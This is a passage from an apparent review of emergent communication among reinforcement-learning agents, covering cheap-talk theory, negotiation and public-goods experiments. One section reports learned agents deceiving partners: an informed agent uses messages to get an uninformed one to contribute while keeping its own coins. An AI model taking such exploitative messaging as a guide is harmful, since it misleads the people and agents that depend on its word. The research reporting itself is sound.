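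The equilibrium in this game is fragile. The speaker gains ½*y* for each unit of *x*, and the listener gains ½*x* for each unit of *y*, so if both drift slightly in the same direction, each gains by going further. But these gains start out tiny. With *x* and *y* at 0.1, the agents win 50.5% of the time instead of 50%. After 10,000 games, the standard error of their win rate is still half a percentage point, as large as the gain. DIAL avoids most of this trial and error. An untrained listener's network already responds slightly to its input, and the speaker learns from the gradient how to use that response.

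Now suppose the coin lands heads 80% of the time. A listener without information should always guess heads, which earns 0.8. If the speaker begins to send B after 60% of tails and 40% of heads, B is evidence of tails, but the chance of tails after a B is still only 0.12/(0.12 + 0.32), or 27%, so the listener should keep guessing heads. It should guess tails after a B only if B is more than four times as likely after tails as after heads. Until then the speaker earns 0.8 whatever it sends, so the reward gives it no incentive to send clearer signals. The two agents can stay indefinitely with a partly informative code that the listener ignores.

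Eccles and colleagues argue that, in general, a listener should ignore messages that are close to random when a task has a single best policy without communication. Researchers often reward agents for behaving somewhat randomly so that they keep exploring. Eccles and colleagues add that this makes the problem worse, because the reward favours meaningless messages from a speaker.

Learners can also settle on a code that is useful but doesn't distinguish every state. Bhatt and Buro (2021), in *Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging For Multi-Agent Communication*, trained pairs in a game with three states, three messages and three actions. In some runs, independent learners used the same message for two states. Bhatt and Buro think this happens when the best action in one state gives only slightly more reward than a safer one. Suppose two states are equally likely, and a bold action gives a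 reward of 7 in the first and 0 in the second, while a cautious action gives 6 and 5. If both states share a message, the listener should choose the cautious action, for an average reward of 5.5. Separate messages would raise the average to 6, but if the listener has already learned to be cautious after either message, the speaker has no reason to use different ones.

In their solution, the speaker chooses informative messages regardless of the reward. It calculates how likely a listener would be to infer the true state from each message, and sends the one that makes this most likely. An unused message counts as perfectly clear, so states that share a message tend to end up with different ones. With this rule, nearly all runs reached the best possible code, including runs on 1,000 randomly generated games with 32 states.

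### How to tell whether messages matter

A learned symbol has no predefined meaning, so researchers have to infer from behaviour whether agents are communicating. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend on what it has seen or what it does, from positive listening, where messages change what the other agent does.

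One measure of positive signalling is speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message *m* and its next action *a*:

SC = Σ *P*(*a*, *m*) log [*P*(*a*, *m*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*m*))]

The sum runs over all pairs of actions and messages. It is 0 if the message gives no information about the action. If two actions are equally common and the message always shows which one will follow, the sum is log 2, or about 0.69.

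Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on games whose payoffs changed at random every round. The agents had partly conflicting interests and could exchange messages before acting. Their messages did predict their actions. The researchers then replaced every message with a random one before it reached the listener, so that no message could have any effect, and trained new agents. Consistency barely changed:

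| Training, in games with two actions | Speaker consistency |
|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 |
| Listeners receive random messages | 0.198 |
| No training of the message output | 0.171 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 |

The last two rows suggest the cause. Each agent used the same layers of its network to choose its action and its message. To act well, these layers had to separate situations that called for different actions, and the message output picked up the same distinction by accident. The correlation almost vanished when agents used separate networks for actions and messages.

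The researchers measured positive listening by the causal influence of communication. They changed the message that an agent received, kept everything else the same, and calculated how much the agent's choice of action changed. The influence was within 2% of its lowest possible value in 89.3% of games with two actions and 99.9% of games with eight. The listeners had little to gain from the messages, because they could see both players' payoffs and predict the other player's action almost as well without them.

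When two copies of S# exchange messages, only the proposals would pass a test of causal influence. A simpler test is to compare the rewards of agents trained with and without a channel. Blanking out the messages of agents that are already trained is less reliable, as Lowe and colleagues point out, because a network may perform badly on any unfamiliar input, even if the messages contained nothing useful.

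### Objectives for the speaker and the listener

In the coin game, each agent's incentive to communicate is proportional to how much the other agent already communicates. Eccles and colleagues therefore gave each agent an extra objective that did not depend on the other agent.

The speaker's objective is to make its messages informative about its own experience. Formally, this is the mutual information

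*I* = *H*(*m*) − *H*(*m* | *x*)

where *x* now stands for what the speaker has experienced and *H* measures unpredictability. A speaker scores well if its messages vary overall but are predictable from its situation. In the coin game, sending A after heads and B after tails scores one bit, while sending A every time scores nothing, and so does choosing at random. Maximising this quantity directly gave poor results, so the researchers set a target that left the speaker somewhat random in each situation.

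To train the listener to let messages affect its actions, the procedure runs the listener's network a second time with the messages blanked out, and rewards the listener for any difference in action probabilities between the two runs.

The two objectives only get the agents to use the channel, so that the ordinary reward can then improve the code. Neither specifies what a message should mean, and most ways of satisfying them would not help with the task.

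The researchers tried this on two tasks. In the first, each agent sees one handwritten digit, and the listener has to name the sum. In the second, Treasure Hunt, one agent can see which of four tunnels contains treasure but can't reach it, while the other can reach it but would have to search. They trained 50 pairs for each combination and counted the runs that ended with a reward too high to achieve without communication:

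| Extra objective | Digit sums | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listener only | 88% | 64% |
| Speaker only | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

Bhatt and Buro later repeated the Treasure Hunt experiment with their own code and 12 runs per condition. Five of the 12 runs succeeded without the extra objectives. All 12 succeeded with both objectives, and all 12 also succeeded with only the speaker's objective.

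The objectives also worked as intended in the digit task. The listener's objective first increased what the speaker could gain by communicating, and only later what the listener could gain. The speaker's objective had the reverse effect. An alternative objective that rewarded the speaker for influencing the listener succeeded in none of the 50 runs, probably because a speaker can change what a listener does without conveying anything about the digit.

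The resulting codes were often incomplete. In a typical successful run of Treasure Hunt, the speaker reported only on the rightmost tunnel, and the listener had to search the other three itself. The listener responded to these reports. When the researchers overrode the channel with the symbol for the rightmost tunnel, the listener reached that tunnel in an average of 36 steps instead of 101.

Both objectives are meant for agents with shared interests. Eccles and colleagues warn that training an agent to reveal its information, or to respond to any message it receives, makes it easier to exploit when interests conflict.

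### Signals from predictions

In Pavlovian signalling, the speaker learns to predict an event instead of learning from reward, and a fixed rule turns its prediction into a signal. The listener then learns from reward how to respond to the signal. Two overlapping papers tested this in a game called Frost Hollow: *The Frost Hollow Experiments* (Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues, 2022) and *Pavlovian Signalling with General Value Functions in Agent-Agent Temporal Decision Making* (Butcher, Brenneis and colleagues, 2022).

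An agent moves along a line of seven positions. It collects heat in the middle and earns a point each time it has enough. Every so often a cold wind blows, and the agent loses all its heat unless it is at one end of the line. It can feel the wind but cannot tell how long ago it last blew. A second program keeps time and learns to predict how many steps remain until the next gust. It sends the agent a 1 if the prediction is three or less and a 0 otherwise, because the agent needs three steps to get from the middle to an end.

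The agent earned nothing without these signals, but with them it came close to its long-run reward after about 600 episodes of 1,000 steps. In the best cases it did about as well as agents paired with an oracle that had the exact timing of the wind. The predictions took fewer than 500 steps to learn.

The speaker can learn this quickly because the wind doesn't depend on the listener. In terms of the coin game, *x* moves away from 0 without help from *y*, which gives the listener something to learn from. But designers still have to decide what the speaker should predict and when it should signal. Neither paper reports training a speaker and a listener end to end on the same task, so the experiments don't show how much time this approach saves.

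An accurate signal can also make agents perform worse. Pilarski and colleagues made the game easier by lowering the heat needed for a point, so that an agent could score by staying in the middle. Agents then did worse with the oracle than without it, apparently because they first had to learn to ignore its warnings.

Pavlovian signalling therefore lies between an end-to-end learner and S#, whose designers fixed the listener's response as well.

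### Engineered and learned protocols on the same task

Two recent studies tested an engineered protocol and a learned one side by side. In both, the agents shared a reward.

In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025) placed two agents on a grid with two goals. The agents had to occupy different goals but could see only two squares away. In the learned version, each agent sent one bit per step and learned how to use it from reward alone. In the engineered version, each agent simulated its next three steps and compressed this plan into a message. On a 10 × 10 grid, the engineered version succeeded 99.9% of the time and the learned one 30.8%. On a 15 × 15 grid, the rates were 96.5% and 12.2%.

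The comparison is less clear than these figures suggest. An engineered message had eight parts with eight possible values each, so it could carry 24 bits, compared with one bit for a learned message. The engineered protocol was also partly learned, because its designers decided that messages should describe a plan but training determined what the symbols meant. Silent agents never succeeded on either grid, but that may be due more to their training than to a need to communicate. On a smaller grid, where agents could see slightly farther, they succeeded about 30% of the time even when the researchers blocked their messages, almost as often as when they could communicate.

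Hill and colleagues tried widening the learned version's channel with more symbols or more messages per step, but nearly every configuration stayed below 1% success. A wider channel also gives the agents more possible codes to search through.

Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, removed the difference in message size. Both of their speakers chose from four symbols, or two bits. The engineered speaker named which of four possible targets was the right one, and the learned speaker had to find its own use for the symbols. In both cases the listener learned its response. The researchers used three simulated robot tasks, with 25 training runs for each condition:

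| Task | Silent | Learned | Engineered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone sees the goal and a ground vehicle must drive there | 0.000 | 0.983 | 0.999 |
| Two arms move a bar and only one knows the target | 0.494 | 0.562 | 0.936 |
| Two humanoids carry an object by fixed handles | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The figures are average success rates. In the first task, the vehicle has no other source of information, and the learned code worked almost perfectly. In the third, each robot can feel through the handles where the other is going, so messages add nothing. The large difference is in the second task, where the learned speaker did not do significantly better than silence. RIAL did somewhat better there, at 0.691, but still fell well short of the engineered speaker.

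This fits the earlier examples. A vehicle that receives no useful messages has no good alternative policy, although a hand-written controller without messages reached 24%. The arms succeed about half the time without messages, so relying on an unreliable message may easily work less well than what they already do.

Chauhan and Bera then started the learned speaker with a partner that already knew how to listen, by copying the networks from a finished run with the engineered speaker. The success rate in the second task rose from 0.562 to 0.857. This improvement cannot all be attributed to the trained listener, because the copied networks also contained the motor skills for moving the bar and these agents had twice as much training in total. The result does show that the learned channel can carry a good code and that further training doesn't destroy it, but the agents could not reliably find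 the code from scratch. All these runs used one family of learning algorithms, and a different one might search better.

The engineered protocols were used for a simpler task than S# was. Their speakers reported a target or a plan to a partner with the same goal, and never had to make an offer that the partner might refuse. The second task is therefore a reason for caution about Cao and colleagues' question, because learners can fail to match a simple engineered code even when neither has any reason to deceive the other.

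### Why codes fail with new partners

The coin game has two perfect codes, and the reward favours neither, so chance events early in training determine which one a pair adopts. If a speaker from a pair that uses A for heads meets a listener from a pair that uses A for tails, the listener guesses wrong every time, although each agent was perfect with its original partner. A game with four states and four symbols has 24 perfect codes, and a speaker and listener from different pairs would agree on only one of the four states on average.

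Chauhan and Bera tested this on the drone and vehicle task, where learning had worked best. They paired the speaker from each of 25 separate training runs with the listener from every other run, making 600 pairs. Success fell from 0.980 with the original partner to 0.144 with a new one.

The codes seem to differ in what their symbols describe, as well as in their labels. A translation table between symbols would have solved the problem if only the labels had differed, but the best table the researchers could construct recovered about 17% of the loss, and even randomly shuffled data recovered about 9%. The learned symbols carried a mixture of information about where the goal was and which way the vehicle should steer, and each pair may have mixed the two differently. A listener that had learned to use symbols as steering instructions could then make little use of symbols that indicate a sector.

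Agents that are copies of one network avoid this problem because they change together. Two copies of S# also understand each other at once, but S# uses the same published phrases with everyone, including people. Pavlovian signals fall between these cases, because a new listener has to learn what the signal is for, but its meaning stays the same for every listener. Butcher and colleagues reused their signaller with a person in virtual reality and changed little more than its timing, although their only participant was a member of the research team.

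Some researchers try to stop agents from forming private conventions. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2023) studies a maze in which the speaker knows the right exit but must find a working phone booth before it can tell the listener. The agents first learn where they can communicate, using a method called off-belief learning. This method trains each agent to interpret its partners' past actions as if they had been random, so no action acquires a special meaning. A speaker at the booth then has no preference between the symbols for "up" and "down". The researchers expected this to help agents work with unfamiliar partners but did not explore it.

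A listener that treats every message as random has no reason to act on it, so the agents still need a shared convention for their arbitrary symbols. Lo and colleagues therefore switch to DIAL in a second stage, where the speaker and the listener form one together. In a game as simple as the coin game, an agent that kept learning could recognise a reversed code within a few rounds. The codes of the drone and the vehicle would take longer to work out, and a partner that was also learning might change its own code in the meantime.

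## What self-interested learners do with a free message channel

Most of the learned codes described so far came from agents that shared a reward, as did the main examples in Lazaridou and Baroni's survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020). An agent that earns its own reward may gain by misleading its partner, and a partner that expects this may do better to ignore the messages. How much such agents can tell each other depends partly on whether the messages are about facts only the speaker knows or about what the speaker plans to do.

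### Talking about private information

Adding a free channel to a game never removes an outcome that was stable without it. Two players who always defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma can therefore keep defecting in a babbling equilibrium, where messages carry no information and are ignored, however many symbols they have. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, concludes that a training run that ends with an unused channel has converged correctly to one of the game's equilibria. A larger channel would not help, because the agents need something that steers them towards a different equilibrium.

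Whether a more informative equilibrium exists depends on how far the agents' interests agree. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked this out in 1982 for a simple game. A sender learns a number θ, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and sends a message. The receiver then chooses a number *y*. It wants *y* to equal θ and loses (*y* − θ)². The sender wants *y* to be slightly higher, at θ + *b*, and loses (*y* − θ − *b*)², where *b* is its bias. For example, the sender might be a department that knows how much money a project needs and wants a little more.

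Suppose *b* is 0.1. If the receiver believed exact reports, a department that needed 0.5 would report 0.6, so the receiver would stop believing them. The receiver can still believe a sender that says only "low", for anything below 0.3, or "high", for anything above it. The receiver's best replies are the midpoints of the two ranges, 0.15 and 0.65. A sender at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both replies. Senders below 0.3 therefore prefer to say "low" and those above it "high", so no sender gains by lying.

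In general, the largest number of distinct messages that an equilibrium can support is the largest whole number *N* for which

2*bN*(*N* − 1) < 1

A bias of 0.05 allows three messages and a bias of 0.1 allows two. At 0.25 or more, only babbling is possible, meaning that the messages carry no information. The formula does not depend on the size of the channel, and Garrido-Merchán calls the result "a hard limit that no architecture can exceed".

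That limit applies to equilibria, however, and learning programs do not always settle into one. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) studied a sender that learns from reward in a version of this game with a finite number of states, and found that no outcome was stable when the sender was biased. In their simulations, the sender used a single message for all states above some threshold. Below it, each state had nearly its own message, but the sender kept inflating its reports by using the message for the next state up. The receiver adjusted each time, so the code kept changing. It was still informative enough that both sides always earned more than in the best equilibrium Crawford and Sobel's theory allows.

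The receiver in this model knew the sender's current policy and always chose the best reply, so it did not have to learn. This removes the difficulty that neither side gains by going first. Calvano and colleagues proved that, with no bias, even a sender that starts with meaningless messages ends up with an informative code. In their baseline case, any stable code achieves at least 98% of the gain possible from perfect communication. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) let both sides learn, and messages became less informative as the bias rose, which is the direction the theory predicts.

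Exploration can also damage a code. A learner must sometimes try random messages, and a receiver that knows this will discount what it hears. Suppose the sender reports the exact state but picks a message at random 10% of the time. The receiver's best guess after a report of 0.8 is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77. Even an unbiased sender then does better to report a state of 0.8 as about 0.83, which brings the guess back to 0.8. Near the top of the range the sender has no room to exaggerate, so neighbouring states share a message.

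### Talking about one's own plans

In the repeated games that S# plays, both players know all the payoffs, so they have no hidden facts to report and the useful messages are about what each player will do. In the 1980s, the economist Joseph Farrell proposed a test for such messages. He called a message self-committing if a speaker would want to carry it out when they expect the listener to believe it.

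A promise to cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma fails this test, because defecting against a trusting partner pays more. The Stag Hunt is different. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The table shows a plain version of the game and a version that Robert Aumann used in 1990 to criticise Farrell's argument:

| First player, second player | Plain version | Aumann's version |
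|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 9, 9 | 9, 9 |
| Stag, hare | 0, 7 | 0, 8 |
| Hare, stag | 7, 0 | 8, 0 |
| Both hunt hare | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |

There are two equilibria, one where both hunters hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. Hunting hare is safe, and in the plain version a player should hunt stag only if the partner has at least a 7/9 chance of doing the same. Announcing "I will hunt stag" can give the listener that confidence. The announcement is self-committing, because if the partner believes it, the speaker earns 9 by hunting stag and 7 by hunting hare.

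Aumann objected that the listener should consider what a speaker planning to hunt hare would say. In the plain version of the game, such a speaker earns 7 whatever its partner does, so it has no reason to lie. In Aumann's version, it earns 8 if its partner hunts stag and 7 otherwise, so it would also announce "stag". Since both kinds of speaker send the same message, the listener should learn nothing from it. This argument is strongest if the speaker has chosen hare before it speaks. But a speaker that is still undecided and expects the listener to believe it has good reason to choose stag.

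Repetition turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a game of this kind. Take the payoffs 0, 1, 3 and 5 and a 0.8 chance of another round after each one, which makes five rounds on average. Suppose each player either always defects or follows the harsh rule of cooperating until the partner defects and then defecting for ever. The expected totals are:

| First player, second player | Expected totals |
|---|---|
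| Both follow the harsh rule | 15, 15 |
| Harsh rule, always defect | 4, 9 |
| Always defect, harsh rule | 9, 4 |
| Both always defect | 5, 5 |

A promise to cooperate is now self-committing, because a player whose promise is believed earns 15 points by keeping it and 9 by breaking it. Aumann's objection still applies, since a player that plans to defect also prefers a trusting partner, which earns it 9 points rather than 5. But compared with defecting, a player that follows the harsh rule gains 6 points if its partner is honest and loses only 1 if not, so the probability it assigns to the partner's promise being honest need only be one in seven. With a 0.6 chance of another round, the required probability is one half.

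*Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), which combines a model with experiments on people, supports this account. Talking reduced people's uncertainty about whether their partner would cooperate but did not eliminate it. According to the model, the payoff for cooperating with a defector therefore still matters when players can talk, though they cooperate more overall. In the example above, lowering that payoff from 0 to −3 raises the required probability from one in seven to two in five.

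Independent learners usually arrive at mutual defection in the repeated game and so never learn the harsh rule that makes the promise worth keeping.

### Negotiating with and without binding words

Cao and colleagues tested what self-interested learners do with free symbols in a negotiation. Each game begins with a pool of up to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent has its own value for each kind of item, between 0 and 10, and cannot see the other's values. The agents take turns either proposing which items they will keep or accepting the other's latest proposal. If they run out of turns, neither gets anything.

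The researchers varied the number of turns at random between four and ten. With a fixed limit of ten, the first agent could wait until the last moment and make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept.

The agents had two channels. One carried proposals, which were binding because the game enacted any proposal the other agent accepted. The other carried strings of symbols that had no meaning at first and did not commit the sender to anything. When the proposal channel was closed, agents still made proposals, but the other agent had to accept or reject them without seeing them.

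In one game between self-interested agents with the proposal channel, the pool held five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. The first agent valued them at 8, 7 and 1 apiece, and the second at 8, 3 and 2. The first opened by asking for three peppers, four cherries and four strawberries, although the pool had only one strawberry. After several offers, the second agent asked for four peppers and one cherry, which would leave the first with one pepper, four cherries and the strawberry. This division is worth 37 to the first agent and 35 to the second. The total of 72 is close to the maximum of 77, which requires each item to go to an agent that values it most.

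With this channel, self-interested agents learned to divide the items fairly. Each received a little over half of what the whole pool was worth to it. Free symbols had no such effect. The table gives the average share of the maximum joint reward over 20 training runs, with 128 test games for each:

| Open channels | Self-interested pairs | Prosocial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Symbols only | 0.75 | 0.99 |
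| Symbols and proposals | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Self-interested pairs did slightly worse with symbols than with no channel, though the difference is much smaller than the standard deviation of 0.22. They also averaged 5.4 turns instead of 3. Prosocial pairs, which trained on the sum of both rewards, closed most of the small gap that remained without communication.

The joint reward makes the self-interested pairs look more cooperative than they were. With symbols alone, they never learned to compromise, and one agent or the other took all the items. In the example above, if the second agent took the whole pool, the pair would still score 57 out of 77, or 0.74, even though the first agent would get nothing. The Nash bargaining solution instead maximizes the product of the agents' gains over what each can guarantee itself, which is 0 in this game. That product is 57 × 0 = 0 when the second agent takes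 everything, compared with 37 × 35 = 1,295 for the negotiated division.

To find out what the symbols conveyed, the researchers trained a separate network to read the messages along with the item pool. It tried to predict each agent's hidden values and the division the agents had agreed on:

| Pairs | First agent's values | Second agent's values | Agreed division | Agreed division, without messages |
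|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 21% | 25% | 94% | 94% |
| Prosocial | 26% | 81% | 80% | 57% |
| Baseline without messages or pool | 20% | 20% | 17% | |

Messages between self-interested agents contained almost no information, and most were one symbol repeated. The network predicted the division well only because these agents always asked for every item, so it could infer the division from the item pool. Among prosocial agents, the second agent reported its values, and the first sent nothing useful but used the second's messages to work out a good division. The prosocial agents had become a speaker and a listener, although their positions in the task were almost the same.

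The two kinds of pair used the same networks and learning method but had different rewards, so the channel was usable. Yet making one agent prosocial does not help its owner much. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues trained one agent against a community of ten, some self-interested and some prosocial. When only one of the ten was prosocial, a self-interested agent that moved first and could make proposals took 81% of the value available to it in games with the prosocial one, or 96% if it could tell who its partner was.

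Cao and colleagues connect their result with Crawford and Sobel's finding that communication breaks down once interests diverge far enough. The result is consistent with that theory but not strictly predicted by it, because the theory allows coarse messages when interests overlap. They overlap here, since both agents gain if each gets the items it values most. An informative equilibrium might exist that these learners never found. The learners also had none of the extra speaker and listener objectives that Eccles and colleagues later introduced, which often determine whether communication emerges even when agents share a reward.

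More importantly, the game was not repeated. Each negotiation had several turns, but the agents kept no memory of it afterwards. Cao and colleagues suspected that this partly explained the failure, and that repeating the game would make messages more trustworthy because a liar would risk punishment in later games. S# needs repetition to make its threats work, and it needs to see every action and payoff. The self-interested learners therefore failed to use free symbols in a setting where S# could not have used its own methods either.

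### Rewarding agents for being influential

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) changed the reward instead of the game. They used Cleanup and Harvest, the river and orchard games from the experiments with contracts, which last many steps and show each agent only part of the map. At each step, every agent sends a symbol that all the others receive at the next step.

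In the standard version, agents learned to choose their symbols from the reward they earned in the game. In the new version, they also received a reward for influence, which compares what a listener does after hearing the message with what it would do on average if it did not know which message the speaker had sent:

influence = Σ *P*(*a* | *m*) log [*P*(*a* | *m*) / *P*(*a*)]

Here *m* is the message and the sum runs over the listener's possible actions *a*. Suppose a listener turns left half the time on average, but 90% of the time after a certain symbol. The influence of that symbol is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. If the listener ignores the symbol, the influence is 0.

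Agents with the influence reward learned faster than those without it, and earned more as a group for most of training in both games. In Cleanup, the best results came from training the messages on influence alone, ignoring the apples the speaker collected. Each result came from five training runs with the best settings the researchers found, so it is less certain how reliably the method works with other settings.

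Jaques and colleagues argue that manipulation is not a danger when agents are rewarded for influencing others through messages, because the listener learns its actions only from its own reward in the game and can ignore messages that do not help it. They also found that agents that were influenced more tended to earn more. The argument rules out a code that harms the listener on balance, but not occasional lies in a code that is mostly useful.

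The influence reward doesn't remove the babbling equilibrium either; it only makes the agents less likely to end up in it. As Garrido-Merchán points out, if the listener ignores every message, none has any influence and the speaker has no reason to prefer one to another. Eccles and colleagues had no success with an influence reward in their digit task, so the listener's starting behaviour and the details of the task probably matter a good deal.

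This is a partial success for Cao and colleagues' question. Nobody told the agents what the symbols should mean, but the agents were not purely self-interested, because part of their reward came from affecting others. Their messages may also have had little in common with the offers and threats of S#. In a related experiment without a message channel, one agent learned to move only when it was pursuing an apple, which told others whether there were apples outside their view but did not promise them anything. The group's total reward also cannot show whether an agent used messages to make others cooperate or only to help them find apples.

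The training procedure in the message experiment also needed the listener's action probabilities to calculate influence, which programs with different owners would not normally reveal. In a later experiment, Jaques and colleagues let each agent estimate its influence from its own predictions of the others' behaviour, but those agents influenced each other through actions instead of symbols.

### Public goods games

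A more direct test of talk in a social dilemma comes from Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in public goods games*. Each player starts with four coins and either contributes all of them to a common pot or keeps them. The game multiplies the pot by a factor *f* and divides it equally. With two players, contributing four coins returns 2*f* coins to the contributor, so it pays only if *f* is above 2. At *f* = 1.5 the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma:

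| First player, second player | Coins |
|---|---|
| Both contribute | 6, 6 |
| Contributes, keeps | 3, 7 |
| Keeps, contributes | 7, 3 |
| Both keep | 4, 4 |

The agents trained on one-round games, each with a factor drawn from 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. Before acting, each agent could send a symbol. The researchers added versions of Eccles and colleagues' two objectives, which reward speakers for informative messages and listeners for reacting to them.

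At *f* = 1.5, agents contributed 2% of the time without messages and 32% of the time with them. The difference was significant for agents trained with REINFORCE, the method that Cao and colleagues had used, but not for agents trained with DQN, which estimates the value of each action.

It is also doubtful that the agents were using talk to agree on cooperation. Keeping the coins earns more in a single round whatever the partner does, so no message gives a self-interested agent a reason to contribute. The listening objective offers a simpler explanation. It rewards agents for changing their action when the message changes, and at *f* = 1.5 a wrong choice costs only one coin. Results for three players in Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Cooperation and Deception in Public Good Games*, an earlier version of the study, point the same way. With three players, contributing pays only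 if *f* is above 3:

| Factor | Better choice for oneself | Contributions, silent | Contributions, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Keep | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | Keep | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 2.5 | Keep | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 3.5 | Contribute | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| 4.5 | Contribute | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 5.5 | Contribute | 1.00 | 0.73 |

Messages raised contributions where contributing went against the individual's interest, but lowered them substantially where it was the best choice for everyone. If the agents had learned to make agreements, contributions should not have collapsed at 3.5. The extra objectives seem more likely to have made the agents worse at choosing the action that gave them the highest payoff.

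The study's clearest finding concerns deception. Orzan and colleagues gave one of two agents an accurate view of *f* and the other a very noisy one, and let only the informed agent send messages. These are the rates at which each agent contributed:

| Factor | Uninformed agent, silent | Uninformed agent, with messages | Informed agent, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
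| 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| 2.5 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| 3.5 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The uninformed agent contributed almost every time it received a message, even at *f* = 0.5, where it gave up four coins and got one back. The informed agent mostly kept its own coins at the two lower factors and took its share of the pot. Messages helped when both agents gained from contributing, but they helped the informed agent exploit its partner when only one did.

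The uninformed agent's obedience is puzzling, since it could have ignored the messages. If the four factors are equally common, the contributions it made without messages earned it about half a coin per game more than keeping everything would have, while those it made with messages earned it almost nothing extra. An agent trained only on its own reward would therefore have had reason to stop listening. This one also earned a bonus for reacting to messages, which Eccles and colleagues had warned would make agents easier to exploit. Messages affected the uninformed agent much less when it kept a statistical model of its noisy observations. At *f* = 0.5, they raised its contributions from 0.36 to 0.47.

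When both agents had a slightly noisy view of *f*, messages raised contributions at *f* = 1.5 from 0.20 to 0.54, and from 0.16 to 0.65 if the agents also modelled the noise. These agents contributed more than those that knew *f* exactly, which Orzan and colleagues say needs further investigation. They describe the increase as communication overcoming uncertainty, but if the agents had pooled their observations, they would have recognised more often that *f* was too low for contributing to be profitable, and a self-interested agent would then have kept its coins.

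Like Cao and colleagues' negotiation, these games end after one encounter, so a deceived agent cannot retaliate and an agent that would keep its promises cannot build trust.

### Signals under evolution

Another way to study the question is to let strategies compete in a population. Players with low payoffs copy those with higher payoffs, so successful strategies spread without any player having to learn. *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (Song, Shen and Han, 2025) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player scores 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1 + *r* for exploiting a cooperator and −*r* for being exploited. Before acting, each player either signals an intention to cooperate or stays silent.

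The study included four strategies. Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2026), in *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation*, extended it to all eight that are possible if a player either signals or not and has a fixed response to a signal and to silence. Five of them matter most. The suspicious cooperator is the only one of the five that was missing from the first study:

| Strategy | Signals? | If the partner signals | If the partner is silent | Pays a reasoning cost? |
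|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | Yes | Cooperates | Cooperates | No |
| Conditional cooperator | Yes | Cooperates | Defects | Yes |
| Strategic defector | Yes | Defects | Defects | Yes |
| Suspicious cooperator | No | Defects | Cooperates | Yes |
| Unconditional defector | No | Defects | Defects | No |

When any player could meet any other, defection won in both studies unless payoffs had little effect on which strategies spread. Conditional cooperators do well against silent defectors, because they recognise each other by their signals and defect against everyone else. But a strategic defector can send the same signal and exploit them. Once such defectors are common, players can no longer use the signal to identify who will cooperate.

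The results changed when players were placed on a grid and met only their four neighbours. Cooperators can then form clusters in which they mostly meet each other, which can sustain some cooperation even without signals. Signals extended the range of *r* over which cooperation stayed high. With all eight strategies, that range reached about 0.3 if the reasoning cost was low, whereas with four strategies cooperation declined rapidly above 0.15.

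Cooperation on the grid did not depend on one winning strategy. With a small *r* and a moderate reasoning cost, four strategies replaced each other in a cycle:

1. Conditional cooperators invade areas of unconditional defectors, because they cooperate with each other and refuse to be exploited.
2. Unconditional cooperators replace them, because they get the same cooperation without paying the reasoning cost.
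3. Suspicious cooperators then move in. They exploit anyone who signals, but cooperate with each other in silence.
4. Unconditional defectors exploit the suspicious cooperators by also staying silent, and the cycle begins again.

In a harsher dilemma, with *r* at 0.2, strategic defectors could disrupt this. For a range of reasoning costs, they exploited the conditional cooperators and then lost ground to unconditional defectors, which avoid the cost. Cooperation was low throughout that range.

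Talk in these models is not entirely free. Sending the signal does not itself reduce a player's payoff, but a defector that signals incurs the reasoning cost and a silent defector does not. The only two strategies that avoid this cost are to signal and always cooperate, and to stay silent and always defect. The models in effect give the signal a meaning by exempting players whose behaviour matches it from the cost. In the four-strategy model without this cost, conditional cooperators survived on the grid only when *r* was 0.02 or less, alongside strategic defectors.

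Random experimentation can also increase cooperation. In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026), players occasionally adopted one of the eight strategies at random instead of copying a neighbour. On three kinds of network where players had about four neighbours, cooperation peaked when they did this about once in a thousand updates. This rate was high enough to break up settled areas of defectors but too low to destroy clusters of cooperators. Random experimentation made almost no difference in a population where anyone could meet anyone.

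These models show that free signals can support cooperation between self-interested players even without repeated play, if cooperators tend to meet each other. They are weaker evidence that a neural network could learn to do the same. A player that copies a conditional cooperator acquires both the signal and the right response to it at once, whereas a network has to learn each while the other may still be useless. The list of eight strategies also guarantees that a conditional cooperator will be present from the start or will eventually appear by chance. Two networks that train only with each other have no such list and no successful neighbour to copy.

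## Learning algorithms that anticipate the partner's learning

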